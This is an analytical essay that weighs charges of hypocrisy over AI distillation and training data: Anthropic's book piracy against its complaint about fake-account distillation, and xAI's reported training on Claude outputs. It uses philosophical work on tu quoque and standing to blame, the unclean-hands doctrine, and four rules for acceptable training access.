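Rejecting a claim because the person who makes it doesn't live up to it is a fallacy known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who smokes but tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The son has reason to be annoyed, but his father's smoking doesn't make it any safer. Likewise, what Anthropic did with books doesn't affect whether the three companies collected Claude's answers through fake accounts.

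Aikin thinks hypocrisy can still matter indirectly. Someone who regularly ignores his own advice may not believe it, which is a reason not to rely on his word. But his situation has to be similar to that of the person he's advising. A child with a 7:30 bedtime can't fairly complain that his father stays up later, because adults need less sleep. The inconsistency also has to be a habit, unlike that of a vegetarian who gives in once to a plate of ribs. And it has to be recent, because someone who has changed his mind, such as an atheist who used to be an altar boy, isn't a hypocrite.

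In February, readers had to take Anthropic's word for much of its accusation, so the company's credibility mattered. Anthropic showed by pirating books that it would break rules for commercial advantage, which is some reason for caution but isn't evidence that it invents facts about its own logs. Reddit alleges that Anthropic gave a false assurance about its crawler, and if Reddit can prove this, it would bear more directly on Anthropic's honesty. American security agencies made similar accusations in September, so readers now depend less on Anthropic's word.

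Anthropic has a bigger credibility problem when it calls distillation "illicit", because that is a judgement about how developers should get their training material. Aikin discusses William Bennett, an American public figure who wrote about virtue and turned out to be a high-stakes gambler. Aikin doubts that the gambling undermined what Bennett said about honesty and loyalty, because the subjects are too different. Anthropic can't use that defence, because its treatment of authors also concerns training material.

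Hypocrisy can also suggest that a rule is impractical. If a company that complains about unauthorised training couldn't build its own model without it, perhaps nobody could. Anthropic's use of books is poor evidence for this, because it later bought millions of them, and Judge Alsup thought it might have reached licensing agreements if it had kept trying. Getting permission from everyone who has posted on the web would be much harder.

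O'Brien and Whelan (2022) argue in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that calling out hypocrisy in politics does more harm than the hypocrisy itself. One of their examples is an Oxford student who campaigned to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes while holding a Rhodes scholarship. Some opponents treated this as proof that the statue should stay. O'Brien and Whelan object that such accusations affect who gets a hearing without addressing whether the person is right. Some of Anthropic's critics made the same mistake when they treated its record as a complete answer to its distillation accusation. But the hypocrisy charge also raised the substantive question of what developers owe the people whose work they train on, which affects far more people than the fake accounts do.

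### Has Anthropic lost the right to complain?

Philosophers call the moral position a person needs to criticise someone else "standing to blame". G. A. Cohen discussed it in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which opens with an Israeli ambassador saying that nothing could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asked whether a representative of Israel was in a position to make that criticism, which is a separate question from whether the criticism was correct. He described two ways to challenge a critic's standing. One is to say that the critic has done something similar or worse, as Musk said of Anthropic. The other is to say that the critic shares responsibility for the act he condemns. A Chinese developer might argue that Anthropic drove it to resellers by refusing to sell it Claude, but this would be a weak argument because the developer could have managed without Claude.

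R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite protects his own interest in avoiding moral criticism while disregarding other people's. Wallace thought that anyone who blames another person commits himself to examining his own conduct just as critically.

Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, describe two students, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school admission test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she doesn't deny that she cheated, but asks who he is to blame her. Fritz and Miller think Jeff is a hypocrite only if he is disposed to blame other cheats but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. If he felt remorse for his own cheating, he could still blame Kate.

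Fritz and Miller argue that people have a right to blame one another because they are moral equals. A hypocrite wants to judge others by a rule without being judged by it himself, so he implicitly rejects that equality and forfeits the right that depends on it. They compare him to a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance.

On this account, Anthropic's standing depends on both the piracy and its current attitude to the pirated books. It later switched to buying books, but it kept the pirated files and presented the settled case as a victory for AI training. A company can't feel remorse, but it can hold itself to the standard it applies to competitors, and Anthropic has not publicly done so. Its lawyers would probably advise against an admission while music publishers are suing over the same downloads. That may explain the silence, but it doesn't restore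 Anthropic's standing.

In 2013, Macalester Bell rejected the idea that people need standing, or a right, to blame others. She argued that mean, petty and arrogant people can blame others, so it isn't clear why hypocrites can't. Blame from a hypocrite can also teach people something or persuade them to behave better. She added that if past wrongdoing disqualified critics, hardly anyone could criticise lying or stealing. Fritz and Miller reply that a petty person need not claim an exemption for himself, that blame can be useful even from someone with no right to give it, and that past wrongdoing disqualifies only those who apply a double standard.

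Fritz and Miller's reply deals with Bell's last point, but their main argument has a weakness. Someone who denies that people are equal still has a right not to be assaulted. Fritz and Miller make an exception for inalienable rights, so their argument depends on why the right to blame should be easier to lose.

In 2019, Daniela Dover went further than Bell. She thought people accept the ban on hypocritical criticism because they picture criticism as either a punishment or a lesson from a moral superior. She concluded that being guilty of the same thing is not a reason for critics to stay out of moral discussion. John Brunero replied in 2024 (abstract on PhilArchive) that some of her arguments fail if the rule against hypocrisy has a wide scope. Under a narrow-scope rule, a guilty person must not blame others. A wide-scope rule forbids only blaming others while excusing oneself, so a critic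 can satisfy it by admitting his own fault. Under the wide rule, Anthropic could keep complaining about fake accounts if it also condemned its own piracy.

Anthropic also needs standing only for the parts of its February post that blame someone. Fritz and Miller define blame as a belief that someone acted wrongly, combined with an attitude such as resentment. Telling other developers how the fake accounts worked is a warning, and it is just as useful coming from a company with a bad record. Even if Anthropic has no standing to blame the companies, other people do, including anyone whose card details resellers stole.

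### The unclean hands defence

The legal defence of unclean hands is a partial counterpart to moral standing. It lets a court refuse to help someone who behaved badly in the matter they are suing over. In *Keystone Driller v. General Excavator* (1933), the US Supreme Court refused to help a patent owner who had paid a man to conceal evidence that might have invalidated the patent. But the Court said the misconduct must have an "immediate and necessary relation" to what the claimant wants from the court.

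If Anthropic sued DeepSeek over fake accounts, that requirement would probably defeat the defence. Anthropic would be suing over lies told to Anthropic, whereas the piracy injured authors. DeepSeek could still argue that pirated books helped make Claude worth copying, but that link is probably too indirect. The defence traditionally applied to requests for court orders, such as injunctions. California courts also allow it against claims for damages, but they still require a direct connection with the dispute.

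Courts may also weigh one side's misconduct against the other's. In *Northbay Wellness v. Beyries* (2015), a lawyer had stolen $25,000 from his client, a marijuana dispensary. A bankruptcy judge ruled against the dispensary because its business was illegal under federal law. The Ninth Circuit reversed because the judge had not weighed the dispensary's wrongdoing against the lawyer's. A judge who followed that approach would not accept "They robbed the robbers" as a complete defence.

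Even a successful defence would only stop Anthropic from getting the court's help. It wouldn't mean that DeepSeek had behaved lawfully, and it wouldn't prevent the US government from prosecuting the fraud or imposing sanctions.

### Do Anthropic's principles conflict?

To decide whether Anthropic has a double standard, its critics need a rule that applies to both practices. Four rules cover most of what people have argued for:

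- **Permission:** nobody may train on another's work without consent.
- **Open access:** anyone may learn from whatever they can reach.
- **Honest access:** public material is free to use, but deceit and broken agreements are not acceptable.
- **No rivals:** anyone may learn from anything, except to build a direct competitor to the source.

| | Permission | Open access | Honest access | No rivals |
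|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages that have no terms about AI | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Scraping Reddit after it objected, as Reddit alleges | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if Anthropic had agreed to the terms | Depends on whether Claude competes with Reddit |
| Buying and scanning print books | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Downloading books from a shadow library | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on what counts as public | Mostly allowed |
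| Training a rival on answers from fake accounts | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Training a rival on answers bought openly | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden by the customer's agreement | Forbidden |

Anthropic can't hold the permission rule, because it would forbid most of Claude's training, including training on second-hand books that Anthropic paid for but whose authors had not agreed to that use. A developer could still train on licensed work, text written by its own staff and books in the public domain, but the rule would forbid nearly every leading model, American or Chinese.

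The open-access rule would permit all of Claude's training and leave Anthropic no grounds for its complaint. Even training on the pirated books would be acceptable, because Library Genesis was open to anyone with an internet connection. But the rule would also permit gaining access under a false identity, which few people would accept. If its supporters add that the access must be honest, they are defending a different rule.

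Anthropic's February complaint, as Fortune quoted it, mentioned fraudulent accounts, terms of service and regional restrictions, all of which fit the honest-access rule. That rule also allows most web scraping, but it is harder to apply to shadow libraries. Anthropic didn't have to lie to Library Genesis, where anyone could download the books, so on a literal reading of the rule it did nothing wrong. But the books were public only because someone else had copied them without permission. If Anthropic is excused because someone else made the books public, a Chinese developer could give the same excuse for buying Claude's answers from an independent reseller, since the reseller would be the one who lied to Anthropic. Anthropic can't accept the excuse for itself and refuse it to the developer.

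It could avoid this problem by saying that material counts as public only if its owner made it public. The honest-access rule would then forbid using both the pirated books and the resold answers. It would also forbid what Anthropic did to Reddit, if Reddit's account is right and Anthropic had agreed to the site's terms. But the rule would let competitors train on Claude answers that customers had chosen to publish, even if that helped them catch up with Anthropic quickly and cheaply.

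The no-rivals rule seems more convenient for Anthropic, because a novel and a coding model aren't close substitutes. The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence gives that distinction some legal support. But Claude does compete with some of the people it learned from, including programmers and websites that answer questions. The rule also doesn't cover how a developer gets its material, so pirating a novel wouldn't break it. And unless it has an exception for published research, it would stop Anthropic's staff from using methods that Chinese developers describe in their papers. A version that covered only the answers of AI models would avoid that problem, but it would look as if Anthropic had written it for its own benefit.

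Honest access, with the stricter meaning of "public", is therefore the best rule for Anthropic to adopt. Anthropic would have to admit that downloading seven million pirated books was wrong. The downloading was secret, industrial in scale and unauthorised, which were also its objections to distillation in September. Anthropic would have broken its own rule, and that is a reason to call it a hypocrite, but the rule itself would be consistent.

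### What did Musk's own company do?

Musk objected to unlicensed AI training years before he criticised Anthropic. In 2023 he threatened to sue Microsoft, alleging that it had trained illegally on Twitter's data. That year the investor Jason Calacanis predicted that Reddit would get $25 million to $100 million from every developer that wanted its posts. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk replied, "They're right." His company later lost a lawsuit against Bright Data over the scraping of X.

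In January 2026 engineers at xAI lost access to Claude through Cursor, a coding program. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*, which credits the story to the reporter Kylie Robison, quotes an email from xAI co-founder Tony Wu. He called the change "both bad and good news" because it would slow the staff down but push xAI to develop its own coding models. According to Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, Wu attributed the cutoff to a new policy that Anthropic was enforcing against its major competitors. Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to its API the year before. Nikita Bier, who runs product operations at X, responded that it was "time to ban Anthropic from X".

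Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff used Claude for coding instead of the company's own Grok. Asking Claude to fix a bug in xAI's software is not distillation, which means training a model on Claude's answers, although Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude to build a competing product. In January, Gergely guessed in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Anthropic had probably cut xAI off to prevent distillation.

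On 30 April, an OpenAI lawyer asked Musk in a California court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. TechRound, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he answered, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," and said that xAI had "partly" done so. He later said it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Validation can mean just comparing two models' answers, which doesn't change either model, but his earlier answer was about training.

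Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) suggests Musk may feel entitled to OpenAI's work because he helped found the company and believes others stole it from him. He has no such history with Anthropic. In June, The Information published a report by Grace Kay about xAI's use of Claude (Kay, in *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*). The report said xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's answers for months, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. After Anthropic withdrew official access, engineers allegedly continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, another company's coding service. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) treats these claims as allegations, and they are weaker evidence than Musk's testimony about OpenAI.

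If the report is right, xAI trained a competing model on Claude's answers and used other people's access when it lost its own, which is much of what Anthropic accused the Chinese companies of doing. The reports don't mention stolen cards or thousands of false identities, and they don't give the number of exchanges, so the deception may have been much less serious.

### Does Musk's record undermine his charge?

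Musk can't use any of the four rules to condemn Anthropic while excusing xAI. Both companies broke the permission rule, and neither broke the open-access rule. Under the honest-access rule, Anthropic's piracy was wrong, but so was xAI's alleged use of Claude after the cutoff. The no-rivals rule is worse for Musk, because it permits most of Anthropic's training but forbids xAI from building a competing model from Claude's answers.

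He could instead rely on copyright law. Copyright probably doesn't protect Claude's answers, so xAI may only have broken a contract, whereas Anthropic copied other people's copyrighted books. That is a real difference, but xAI would have to meet the same standard. Grok 3 could reproduce much of the first Harry Potter novel, which strongly suggests that xAI had trained on the text. It doesn't show where xAI got the text, though, and a company that bought its books would have a better defence than Anthropic had.

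Musk's appeal to standard practice doesn't help him either. If a practice is acceptable because most AI companies follow it, Anthropic can say the same about scraping the web. If being common doesn't make a practice acceptable, xAI can't defend itself that way.

Still, rejecting Musk's claim because of xAI's conduct would be the same fallacy as rejecting Anthropic's accusation because of the pirated books. Alsup's findings about the books would be true even if Musk had never mentioned them, and they are in a public court order, so readers could check them when Musk wrote "This is just a fact." His record is more relevant to whether he sincerely objects to taking other people's work. By Aikin's tests, the evidence against him is fairly strong, because the alleged training on Claude was similar to what he condemned, went on for months and had begun before his February posts. It is unclear whether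 he knew about it at the time. But on Fritz and Miller's account, he could be a hypocrite based on the OpenAI case alone, if he thinks taking others' work is wrong and excuses it in his own company.

SpaceX's lease of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May complicates both companies' positions. The centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Gergely estimates that it provided about 45 per cent of SpaceX and xAI's computing capacity. Anthropic planned to use it to serve Claude's subscribers. If Musk still believed that Anthropic had built Claude from stolen work, his company was now making money by helping Anthropic sell Claude. Cohen's second challenge would then apply to him, because he would share responsibility for what he condemned. A later deal can't make his February posts insincere, but he would find it hard to repeat them in good faith.

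Anthropic was paying a company that had reportedly ignored its ban. It isn't clear whether Anthropic knew about the alleged training when it signed the lease, and a company may do business with someone who has wronged it. But if Anthropic treats distillation by Chinese companies as an attack and distillation by the company it leases from as a private matter, it needs a reason for the difference. It could cite the danger of Chinese military use or the scale of the fraud, but it couldn't also claim that training on Claude without permission is equally wrong whoever does it.

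### Which critics are consistent?

Critics who object to both practices are consistent, even though their position would require big changes to the AI industry. A novelist who has never trained a model can condemn Anthropic for taking her books and MiniMax for taking Claude's answers. She has little reason to enjoy Anthropic's misfortune, though, since her work may now have helped to train two models without her consent. She also can't accept that releasing open-weight models makes up for this unless she thinks giving something away excuses taking it without permission.

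People who accept both practices can also be consistent, if they stop calling either one theft. The critic on X who thought the Chinese companies were only learning from Claude, as Claude had learned from the internet, can't also say that Anthropic stole the internet, though he can complain that Anthropic wants a protection it denies to others. He still has to decide what he thinks about fake accounts and pirated books. Variant, which defends distillation but not fraudulent accounts, is closer to honest access than to open access.

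Pimentel challenges developers to explain why they may train on others' text but others may not train on theirs. That challenge is compatible with either view. Anthropic can answer that it objects to the deceit of using fake accounts. That answer doesn't cover a customer who buys access openly and ignores the ban on training rivals. In that case, Anthropic has to argue that the customer agreed to its terms, which is also Reddit's argument against Anthropic.

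Critics who condemn only one side need a relevant difference between the two. Some of Anthropic's critics argued that the Chinese companies had paid, but this became harder to maintain after the allegations about stolen cards. Fritz and Miller describe a woman, Olivia, who blames herself and everyone else for lying but never blames Paige, whom she adores. They think Olivia loses her standing to blame just as a hypocrite does, because she makes an exception without a good reason. The same applies to someone who attacks Anthropic's training but makes excuses for xAI or DeepSeek, or who condemns DeepSeek's fake accounts but excuses Anthropic's pirated books.
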